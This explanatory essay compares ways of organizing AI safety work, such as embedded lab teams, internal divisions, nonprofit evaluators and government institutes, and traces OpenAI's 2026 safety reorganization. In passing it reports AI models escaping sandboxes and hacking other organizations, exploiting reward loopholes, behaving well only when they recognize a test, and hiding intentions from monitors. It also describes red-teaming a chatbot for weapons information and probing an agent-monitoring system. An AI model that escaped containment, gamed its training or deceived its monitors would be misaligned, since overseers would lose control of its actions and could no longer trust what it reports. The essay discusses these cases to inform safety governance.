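# Where to house AI safety work: inside AI companies or in separate organizations

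## What AI safety work is and where it can be housed

AI safety work is the research, testing and advice that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train these models and are known in the field as labs. Labs employ many of the specialists who study the dangers of their models. Others work for charities, government bodies and universities, and must ask the labs for much of what they want to examine.

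Where AI safety specialists work affects what they can see, what they can publish and whether anyone with power over a model listens to them. A lab's employee can examine a model months before the public hears of it, but the lab pays that employee's salary and may object to publication. Outsiders can usually speak more freely but see less. Labs, governments and donors have tried several ways around this problem, and they still disagree about which approaches should get the funding and the few available experts.

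### The kinds of work

Alignment research examines how reliably AI systems behave as their makers intend, and how to make them more reliable. The AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, lists it beside "control", the study of how to oversee a system that is already somewhat misaligned. Much of this research can be done without access to unreleased models. A university group can study a product already on sale, download a model whose developer has published it, or train a small model itself. But results from a small or old model may not carry over to a new one, and only an AI company has the data and computers to try a new training method at full scale.

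Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or carry out AI research by itself. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the British institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm. Such an exercise tests a model's safeguards as well as its knowledge.

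A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities or behaviour before release, so the evaluator needs the unreleased model or at least detailed information about it. Anyone with an account can attempt such tests after release, but the results come too late to affect the release. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out a pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 to judge how well the model could do AI research. Most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR added a small number of its own tests during 10 business days of access. It took no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text.

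Monitoring means watching what models do in use and flagging behaviour that looks dangerous. It depends on records of conversations and actions, which the lab normally holds. Monitoring a released product does not require access to unreleased models. But labs also use their newest models internally as agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and anyone who checks the monitoring of those agents needs access inside the company too. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

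Incident investigation begins after something has gone wrong. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI models escaped their sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and hacked other organizations' systems. An outsider can use the victims' records to reconstruct what happened on their systems in such an attack. To learn why the model did it, an investigator needs access to the lab's logs and staff, and often to the model, which the lab may not have released.

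The last kind of work is advising on whether to release a model, when, and with which safeguards. An adviser needs evidence about the unreleased model, though somebody else may have run the tests. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how OpenAI organized this work at the time. A Preparedness Team tested models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which could send a case upward with recommendations. The company's leadership made the decision, and the board of directors could overrule it. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, so the board relied on people the chief executive had chosen for its information.

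An outsider can therefore do a good deal of alignment research without a lab's cooperation, but much less of the other work. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research even on released models, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban from the platform or legal action.

### Five places to put it

| Arrangement and current example | Who employs the staff | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can dissolve the unit |
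|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded team: OpenAI's safety teams | The lab | The lab | The lab's managers | The lab's executives |
| Separate internal division: the Anthropic Institute | The lab | The lab | The lab's leadership | The lab's leadership |
| Independent nonprofit: METR | The nonprofit | Mostly donors | Each lab, by agreement | The nonprofit's board |
| Arm's-length institute: the UK's AI Security Institute | The government | Taxpayers | Each lab, by agreement | Ministers |
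| Separate safety-focused lab: Anthropic | The new lab | Investors and customers | The new lab itself | Its board and owners |

In an embedded team, safety staff work within the research or product teams and report to those teams' managers. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that OpenAI placed its safety teams under a single vice president for both research and safety in July 2026, which moved the company closer to this pattern.

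A separate internal division stays in the same company but has its own head, budget and reporting line. Anthropic's institute, created under co-founder Jack Clark, took in the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what the company's models can do. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the institute's size at about 30 people. It is only a loose example of a safety division, because some of its staff are economists and social scientists, and Anthropic describes its task as telling the world what the company learns, which is quite different from ruling on releases. In both internal arrangements, the lab can also reorganize the unit at will, and outsiders may struggle to tell what has happened. For example, OpenAI denied an August 2026 report, covered in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*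 (2026), that it had disbanded its Preparedness team.

Independent nonprofits are charities that study or evaluate the labs' models from outside. METR, which split off from another research nonprofit, gets most of its funding from donations and a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, but it uses large amounts of free computing credits from the companies it studies.

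An arm's-length institute gets its money from government, or from government and industry jointly, but its funders do not direct its findings. The British institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is part of a government department, so it is more clearly independent of the labs than of ministers. Its official status does not guarantee that labs will give it models to test. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026.

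Some founders have instead started a new lab with safety as its stated purpose. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, is a public benefit corporation, meaning its charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company gains power over it in stages. Anthropic appears twice in the table because a new lab must still decide where to put its own safety staff.

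Since September 2026 a mixed form has appeared, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that such evaluators would have access comparable to an Anthropic employee's, observing models during training and questioning staff directly. Unlike members of embedded teams, they answer to another employer. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic conceded that no standards yet exist for what the evaluators may see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. A METR team began work on similar terms in October.

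### Three tests for any arrangement

Independence is the ability to reach and publish a finding the lab dislikes without losing money, a job or access to the lab's models. Most definitions stress money. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* refers to freedom from commercial and contractual entanglement with developers, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. But a charity that takes no money from a lab can fear losing access to its next model if it publishes a harsh report. Under the broader definition, METR is far more independent than an OpenAI employee and less independent than a critic who wants nothing from any lab.

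Safety workers' access to unreleased models, records of a model's reasoning, training data, staff and documents varies a great deal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four labs gave the nonprofit unusual access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their conclusions less reliable.

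Influence is the power to change what a lab trains, uses internally or releases. Its strongest form is stop authority, the formal right to delay or forbid a release or a training run. Most influence is weaker and harder to trace. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reported that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Crediting that pause to a safety team would require knowing that the team asked for it and that OpenAI would otherwise have kept training.

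An arrangement that does better on one of these tests can do worse on another. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR see a great deal and in return held a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from an outsider's report before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers. Readers therefore got a well-informed outsider's conclusions but had little way to check them.

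Two slower processes, capture and mission drift, can spoil an arrangement that starts well. Capture happens when a checker comes to serve the interests of those it checks. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned against one route to capture, letting the same organization sell services to a developer and later audit it. Mission drift is an organization's gradual move away from its founding purpose, usually toward what brings in money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later took on a profit-seeking structure to attract capital, and its critics regard it as the standard case of mission drift.

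### A worked example

A safety worker averts a danger only if three things happen in turn. Someone must see the danger, report it to people who could do something, and persuade them to act. The chance of success is therefore a product:

chance averted = chance seen × chance reported once seen × chance acted on once reported

This example uses invented numbers to show how detecting, reporting and acting on dangers combine. Suppose an embedded team sees 90% of dangers because it works directly with the model. It reports half of those, since its members worry about their careers or defer to colleagues, and managers act on 40% of the reports. The team averts 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18, or 18% of dangers. Now suppose an outside body sees only half of the dangers but reports 90% of those, and the lab, which has no obligation to it, acts on 30% of the reports. The outside body averts 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3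 = 0.135, or 13.5% of dangers.

Both figures are low even though each body is excellent at one step, because the steps are multiplied together and a weak one lowers the result. Deeper access might let the outside body see 90% of dangers, which would raise its result from 0.135 to 0.243. But if it had to accept a redaction right in exchange for that access, and this cut its reporting from 90% to 50%, the result would fall back to 0.135.

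If both bodies work on the same lab and their failures are statistically independent, meaning that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other, a danger gets past both with probability 0.82 × 0.865, or about 0.71. Together they avert the remaining 0.29, which is more than either averts alone but less than the 0.36 that an embedded team would avert by itself if it reported everything it saw.

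The 0.29 figure depends on the two failing independently, which there are good reasons to doubt. The total would stay at 0.18 if the outside body averted only dangers that the embedded team would have averted anyway, and would reach 0.315 if the two never averted the same dangers.

Outside evaluators often share people and ideas with the labs, which can make them less independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside evaluation of frontier AI safety. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) points out that this pool overlaps heavily with the labs' own staff and contractors. It also cites other researchers' warning that evaluators and lab employees, who often share friends and schools of thought, may form a "monoculture" that sees the risks in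 the same places. The chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, for example, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. People hired from labs bring knowledge that an outside body could hardly get otherwise, but they may also bring the labs' blind spots.

Shared evidence has a similar effect. When an outside evaluator relies on the lab's benchmark scores, as METR largely did for Mythos 5.1, an error in those scores misleads both. A model that behaves well only under test conditions will also look safe to both. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, warns that capable models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

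The same executives also decide whether to act on either body's reports. Suppose that in half of all cases competition is so fierce that they would ignore any warning, and that in the other half they act on 80% of the embedded team's reports and 60% of the outsider's. On average they still act on 40% and 30% of the reports, so the embedded team alone still averts 18% and the outsider alone 13.5%. Together, the two now avert about 27% instead of 29%.

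An outside organization can also make an embedded team more likely to report dangers. An employee who expects an outsider to publish the same problem soon has less reason to keep quiet, and a manager has less reason to suppress the warning. If the outsider's presence raised the embedded team's reporting rate from 50% to 70%, the two together would avert about 35% of dangers, more than if they failed independently.

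## The case for placing safety staff in the teams that build models

Safety staff on the teams that build models can influence training, when a lab makes many of the choices that determine how safe a model will be. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its better attempts. If the scoring system has a loophole, the model may learn to cheat, and the easiest fix is to close the loophole during training. A safety team that first sees the model when it is finished can measure the cheating and build filters for it, but to remove it, the team would have to persuade the lab to repeat part of the training.

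*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several safety measures that are part of training. OpenAI was improving its reward models, which score another model's work, to catch unsafe behaviour across more kinds of task. It was also training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and reducing behaviour that exploits weak graders or oversight. The people who run the training have to make these changes themselves or let safety staff work on their code.

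Some dangers also arise before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling severe risks, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Other OpenAI models had already escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Safety staff who only review finished models would be too late to address either problem.

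Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in a July 2026 memo to staff that "the demands on safety continue to increase", Zeff reported for WIRED. Chen said that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened as a result, which left the company with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a separate statement, he called for safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

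Suppose a central team needs three weeks to test a finished model. That is about a ninth of a six-month development cycle but half of a six-week one. Managers who would accept the wait in the longer cycle might refuse it in the shorter one, or press the team to test less. Safety staff who have followed the model from the start can do much of the testing during development.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the company's reorganization in similar terms. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on the Financial Times, quotes him as saying that technological advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The Next Web argued more bluntly on the company's behalf that a central risk team can become a place where warnings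 are filed and forgotten, because the people who write the assessments are not those closest to the models.

OpenAI's new monitoring system shows what integration can mean in practice. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It makes sense to page both researchers and safety staff, because the researchers know what the model was supposed to be doing and the safety staff know what a dangerous deviation looks like. But they can respond together without reporting to the same manager, so this example supports close cooperation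 more than a merged chain of command.

### OpenAI's reorganization, March to August 2026

OpenAI merged its chains of command in stages. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026) cited a March report by The Information that Chen now oversaw safety and Brockman oversaw security. Altman, the chief executive, had given up direct oversight of safety while OpenAI prepared its next major model. A month earlier, the company had dissolved its Mission Alignment team, one of several standalone safety teams it has set up and closed.

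In early July Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and run its safety systems group since 2024, told colleagues that week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, replaced him on an interim basis and reported to Glaese. Zeff wrote that Heidecke's departure followed the reorganization, but did not report that one caused the other.

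Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. If these accounts are right, then over about four months the integration that brought safety staff closer to the models also moved the head of safety systems two steps further from the chief executive, who has the most power to stop a model.

The next change affected the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The team still had a head in July, as Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, held the post. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and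 cyber risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

OpenAI disputed the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published the denial.

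Both accounts describe preparedness work divided by subject, but they differ on whether the people doing it still form a team. If cyber specialists now report to the managers of the groups building the models, OpenAI has fully embedded them. If they report to Jain, OpenAI has kept a safety unit with its own head and moved it inside the research organization. The second arrangement protects the specialists better, because a model team's manager cannot decide their pay or promotion alone, but it weakens the claim that safety staff now work in the teams that build the models.

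OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the change. It described the move as streamlining, ahead of an expected stock market listing, and Altman had told staff to cut back on what he called side quests. The reorganization may still be good for safety, but because OpenAI had commercial reasons for it, it is poor evidence that the company's leaders had found the old structure unsafe. Some employees were uneasy, and one source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough.

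In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in other safety-critical industries. Somebody who works on the run every day is well placed to write such a document but badly placed to judge whether it is good enough.

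### Why researchers choose to work inside labs

Safety researchers who take jobs at labs tend to give practical reasons. They can study unreleased models, where new kinds of misbehaviour are likely to appear first. They also get far more computing power than most universities or charities can offer, so they can run many more small experiments and a few very large ones. And they have experienced colleagues who can tell them within a day if an idea has already been tried and failed.

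Many also argue that labs adopt safety research more readily and sooner when their own staff produce it. An outside researcher's idea improves a model only if someone at the lab reads the paper, believes it and finds time to try it. A researcher inside the lab has a manager with a duty to argue for using good results. People who expect extremely capable AI within a few years find this argument especially strong, since they doubt that labs will adopt outside work in time.

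Another argument for working at labs is that if everyone worried about catastrophic risks refused to, the jobs would go to people who worried less, and fewer people inside the labs would dissent. However, safety jobs at labs attract many applicants, so the next candidate may be almost as skilled and just as concerned. A newcomer who hopes to make colleagues more cautious may also gradually become less cautious, without ever hearing a good argument for the change. High salaries and company shares make it harder for researchers to judge their own motives.

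Safety research can also speed up the development it is supposed to make safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is widely regarded as an alignment technique, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. Embedded researchers are likely to produce many results that serve both purposes, because their managers have good reason to fund them. A product manager probably has less reason to fund research that might show the product should be withdrawn. Outside researchers have more freedom to choose unpopular questions. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, pioneered work on AI control before labs took it up.

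Most of these are reasons to work at a lab in any department, since a separate safety division could offer the same models, computing power and pay. Only the short path from result to use favours a place in the team that trains the model. A researcher in a separate division would still have to persuade that team to use a result, though unlike an outsider they would already have access to the team.

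### One manager for safety and speed

The main objection to OpenAI's arrangement is that the same person is responsible for both safety and research progress. When a safety measure delays a model, Glaese and her superior, Chen, both have to weigh the benefit against the delay. They may often get the balance right, but they can decide without anyone of equal rank arguing for caution, and the board may never learn of the disagreement. Critics cited by The Next Web say a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately.

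Such a manager has to weigh large expenses and long delays. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It also reported that tighter security for its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Such delays would affect an executive whose success depends on research output more than a separate head of safety, who would therefore find it easier to insist on precautions, whether useful or wasteful.

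David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning in the autumn of 2026. He complained that the company rushed from launch to launch and left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Chen treated short release cycles as something safety teams must adapt to, whereas Robinson saw the pace as part of the danger. Involving safety staff earlier would not have answered his complaint if everyone was still working to the same deadline.

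Robinson also attacked OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He wanted labs to copy nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have backup systems to catch human errors. A backup is less useful if it fails for the same reason as the first safeguard, and two teams under one manager may give way to the same pressure. Still, Robinson blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. He had also worked there for three and a half years, mostly before the 2026 changes, so his resignation can't be treated as a judgment of them.

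OpenAI has rejected the charge of carelessness and says that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Dividing preparedness work by subject can also leave nobody aware of how risks combine. For example, a cyber specialist might judge a model's hacking skills tolerable because the monitoring system would catch any misuse. A colleague who studies deception might find that the model can sometimes hide its intentions from monitors, but consider this tolerable because the model cannot do much damage. Each judgement is reasonable on its own, but together they imply that the model could do serious damage undetected, which only someone who read both assessments would notice.

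OpenAI can reply that it has people responsible for the wider view. It says the subject leaders all report to Jain, and its Preparedness Framework assigns the wider view to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leadership and draws its members from across the company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the company had consolidated all its safety governance under this group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. But Axios reported that Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, the same month the company reportedly split up the Preparedness team. The formal structure remained, but OpenAI lost people who knew how the parts fit together.

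Supporters of embedding have a better reply, that the people who know about a fault should also be able to repair it. A central unit may see every risk and still have to ask others to fix each one. In the previous section's worked example, an embedded team averted 18% of dangers. Suppose that a central unit saw 70% of dangers and others acted on 30% of its reports. It would have to report 86% of the dangers it saw to match the embedded team, and even if it reported all of them, it would avert only 21%.

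The comparison changes if embedding makes people report much less. If the embedded team reported only a fifth of what it sees, instead of half, it would avert about 7% of dangers, and the central unit could match that by reporting roughly a third of what it sees. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much less candid safety specialists become when they work for the people they review. An organization chart can suggest where to look for this effect, but it can't be used to measure it.

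Experience in computer security offers some support for embedding. Many software companies now ask developers to check for security flaws as they write code, instead of leaving this to a separate team at the end. The Next Web called this an improvement and said plenty of security organizations had made the change, but it named none. The comparison has limits, because a company can embed security specialists and still hire outsiders to attack the finished product. Unlike conventional software, an AI model may also change its behaviour when it recognizes a test, and a team that has spent months building and tuning the tests may be slow to suspect that the model has learned to pass them.

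### What would show that embedding works

If embedding works as Chen and Brockman expect, safety problems should lead to changes in training sooner. To test this, a lab could record when somebody first noticed each problem, when the training team changed something in response, and whether the problem came back. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same week as Glaese's promotion, and acknowledged that the model showed concerning misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. GPT-5.6 could serve as a baseline for later models if OpenAI ran the same tests on each.

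Even a clear improvement would be hard to interpret, since OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and slowed some of its training in August. A lab could learn more by embedding safety staff in some model teams a few months before others and comparing the results. It would have to choose the first teams at random, because if managers volunteered, the most safety-minded would probably go first, and their teams might have done better anyway.

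Outside testers could help measure what an embedded team misses. Suppose they found 20 serious flaws in a model, and the lab's internal records showed that the embedded team had already noticed 15, reported nine of those to management and seen six of the nine fixed. The team would have detected 75% of the flaws, reported 60% of those it detected and secured fixes for 67% of those it reported, so the lab would have fixed 30% overall. This method probably overstates the embedded team's performance, because outsiders with limited time tend to find the easier flaws, which the team is also more likely to know about. But it would show at which step warnings were lost, and a lab could repeat it after each reorganization.

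The hardest thing to measure is whether embedded staff can still say no. If a team never asks for a delay, its early work may have made delays unnecessary, or its members may have learned not to ask. A lab could tell which by recording every request, who made it, who decided and why, and by letting its board or an outside body read the record. The Next Web proposed the simpler test of whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers it. OpenAI announced its August slowdown, but when The Next Web wrote about the reorganization, the company had not said who decided to slow down. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the safety staff persuaded their managers or the managers had already decided.

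## The case for a separate safety division inside the company

A separate safety division can see almost everything an embedded team sees, but its staff do not report to a manager whose success depends on finishing the next model. They still work for the chief executive, who can replace the division's head, cut its budget or close it. Advocates therefore want to shield the division from the chief executive too. Its staff could then report bad news almost as freely as outsiders do, while keeping their inside access.

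### Protections borrowed from independent agencies

Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, takes his model from American agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. A president who controlled the bank directly might use it to overheat the economy before every election and leave the damage for later. Several rules make such control difficult. The bank's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so one president cannot quickly replace them all. A president can dismiss them only for cause, such as misconduct. The bank also funds itself with the interest on government securities, so nobody can punish it by cutting its budget.

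Caputo would give a lab's safety teams similar protections. The board would have to ratify appointments, which would stop a chief executive from filling the teams with compliant people. Members would have protection from removal and would report directly to the board. Their money would come from a fund that did not depend on the company's growth, so they could oppose a profitable launch without risking their jobs.

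Caputo made the proposal in October 2024, nearly a year after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for being "not consistently candid" with it. Altman was back within days, and new directors replaced the old board. Caputo concluded that a board cannot oversee a lab on its own and needs protected staff inside the company. Such staff would have given the directors a second source of information about what Altman was doing, but it is less clear how they could have kept the directors in office. Caputo concedes that even well-designed institutions might not be enough, and cites Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who doubts that unusual corporate structures can restrain the profit motive.

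The proposal would also slow decisions and take money from other work. A similar objection, that independent agencies obstruct an executive who is supposed to be in charge, has made American courts less tolerant of them. Caputo answers that the case for a check is stronger inside a lab, because a president is at least meant to serve the public, whereas a lab's chief executive also has to serve investors. He still thinks the public would need outside regulation.

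The analogy to the Federal Reserve is weakest on who can change the rules. Congress wrote the Fed's protections into law, and a president cannot repeal them alone. A lab's safety rules are usually company policy, which the people they constrain can propose to rewrite. A lab could make its promises harder to break by putting them in its charter, or by giving the head of safety a contract that guarantees several years' pay after a dismissal without cause. It could also place money in a trust. Funding a division of 50 people for three years, at $1 million per person per year, would cost $150 million, which a large lab could afford. Computing power is much harder to set aside, because chips age quickly and every other team wants them.

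Protection from dismissal mainly makes people more willing to report. In the previous section's example, a central unit saw 70% of dangers and managers acted on 30% of its reports. If its staff reported half of what they saw, the unit would avert 10.5% of dangers. If protection raised their reporting rate to 90%, it would avert 18.9%, only slightly more than the embedded team's 18%. If the unit also had enough authority that managers acted on half of its reports, the figure would rise to 31.5%. A division whose staff are protected but have no say in decisions may therefore do little better than an embedded team.

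### Three lines of defence

Other companies have a standard way of dividing responsibility for risk, called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company could adopt it.

The first line consists of the people who make the product and manage its risks. In a lab, these are the research leads, the product managers and the executives above them. The second line gives them specialist help, and monitors and challenges how they handle risk. It usually includes risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff, often under a chief risk officer. Both lines are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the work of the other two lines and reports to the board.

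Suppose a lab wants to know whether a new model could break into computer networks. First-line researchers would run the tests and build safeguards. Second-line specialists would check whether the tests covered the most likely kinds of attack, and might insist on more tests. An internal auditor would check whether the researchers had skipped any required tests and how the company had handled the specialists' objections, then report to the directors.

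An embedded safety team belongs to the first line, while a separate division is closest to the second, which has attracted much of the criticism. Critics cited by Schuett argue that second-line staff in banks sat too close to the people making profits and came to share their appetite for risk. These staff often lacked the skill to challenge a trader's decisions and may not have realized that they saw only what the first line chose to show them. Other critics warn that when several groups are responsible for a risk, each can assume that another has dealt with it.

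*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) focuses on the third line of defense, internal audit. Non-executive directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the managers they supervise. A chief risk officer can tell them how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell them how far to trust that estimate, for instance by pointing out flaws in the method behind it.

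Auditors at a lab could examine how researchers choose which dangerous capabilities to test for, and sit in on the meetings where researchers interpret the results. They could also check whether the company follows its safety framework when doing so would mean an expensive pause. Schuett suggests that auditors could also serve as a contact for whistleblowers. An engineer who thought a model was dangerous, and whose manager had threatened to fire anyone who said so, could go to the auditors without taking secrets outside the company.

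Schuett admits that executives often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. Audits would also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an auditor would plausibly have found flaws that took further weeks or months to correct. When he wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), discusses practical questions such as how much technical information auditors need and how often they should report. It also considers whom to hire, since a lab has to balance information security against the auditors' independence.

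There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors across 166 countries, 75% said their organizations used it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works. Its popularity grew fastest after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when regulators began recommending it, so companies mostly adopted it in response to the crisis rather than because it had prevented one. Internal audit alone has somewhat better support. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without audits. The sample was small, however, and managers may perceive less risk after an audit even if the risk hasn't fallen.

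### Where a warning can stop at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group shows how much a safety body's power depends on details. In Caputo's account of 2024, the group stood between the Preparedness Team's testers and the company's leadership and board. The testers could send urgent findings straight to the group's chair. But if its members thought the testers were mistaken, they could recommend doing nothing, and the warning might go no further. The leadership could reject any advice it received, and the board could step in only if it knew about the problem.

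The chief executive chose the members of the group handling the warning after consulting the board, but no rule protected them from removal by the chief executive. Membership rotated every year, which Caputo thought left the group little room to build institutional memory.

The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 gives the leadership even more discretion. It defines the leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. The leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and the framework no longer mentions consulting the board. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs to make, so one appointee can decide what the group recommends. The leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation, because the group has no power to "filibuster".

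This last rule has a reasonable purpose. A committee that could block a decision by failing to meet would have a veto without responsibility for the consequences, and in an emergency somebody has to act quickly. But emergencies usually call for stopping a model or adding safeguards, so OpenAI could let its leadership bypass the group for those purposes and still require the group's opinion before a release.

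Other parts of the 2025 framework make warnings harder to suppress. OpenAI commits to documenting relevant reports to the group and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework. The board's safety committee can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. A warning that reaches the group should therefore leave a record even if the leadership ignores it, but there may be no record of a concern that a tester decides not to raise.

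These rules were still in force in May 2026, when OpenAI issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. The new document refers to the 2025 rules for details of how the company governs releases. OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Under the new framework, the head of preparedness is one of the people who may propose changes to it, although the person in that post moved to other work within a few months.

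By Caputo's standards, the group became slightly less independent after he criticized it. The chief executive or a designate still controls appointments, the framework gives members no protection from removal, and the leadership decides how much money and staff the safety work receives.

### One officer at Anthropic, two councils at Google DeepMind

Anthropic has given much of this responsibility to one person, the "responsible scaling officer." Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. The officer also received reports of possible breaches and had to tell the board about serious ones. An officer who shares in the decision has more influence than a group that only gives advice.

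That same month the post went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. A co-founder has the standing to disagree with a chief executive, and dismissing one would be embarrassing. But Kaplan also led the research that the policy was meant to restrain, so he had to weigh safety against progress, much as OpenAI's vice president for research and safety now does. Schuett's model would separate the two roles by placing the head of research in the first line and having someone else check the decisions.

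Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on committees. Schuett described its Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethical principles for AI. By 2025 a second body, the AGI Safety Council under co-founder Shane Legg, was studying the risks of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The company's chief operating officer co-chaired the older council. Committees of senior people can bring several kinds of expertise to a decision, and a whole committee would be harder for an executive to remove than a single officer. But most members have other jobs in the company, which may matter more to their careers than their committee work.

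Neither company's published rules gave these people the protection from removal or the separate fund that Caputo wants. Anthropic came closer to giving a safety official real authority, and Google DeepMind spread the responsibility more widely. But senior managers at both companies largely supervised themselves.

### What happened to OpenAI's standalone teams

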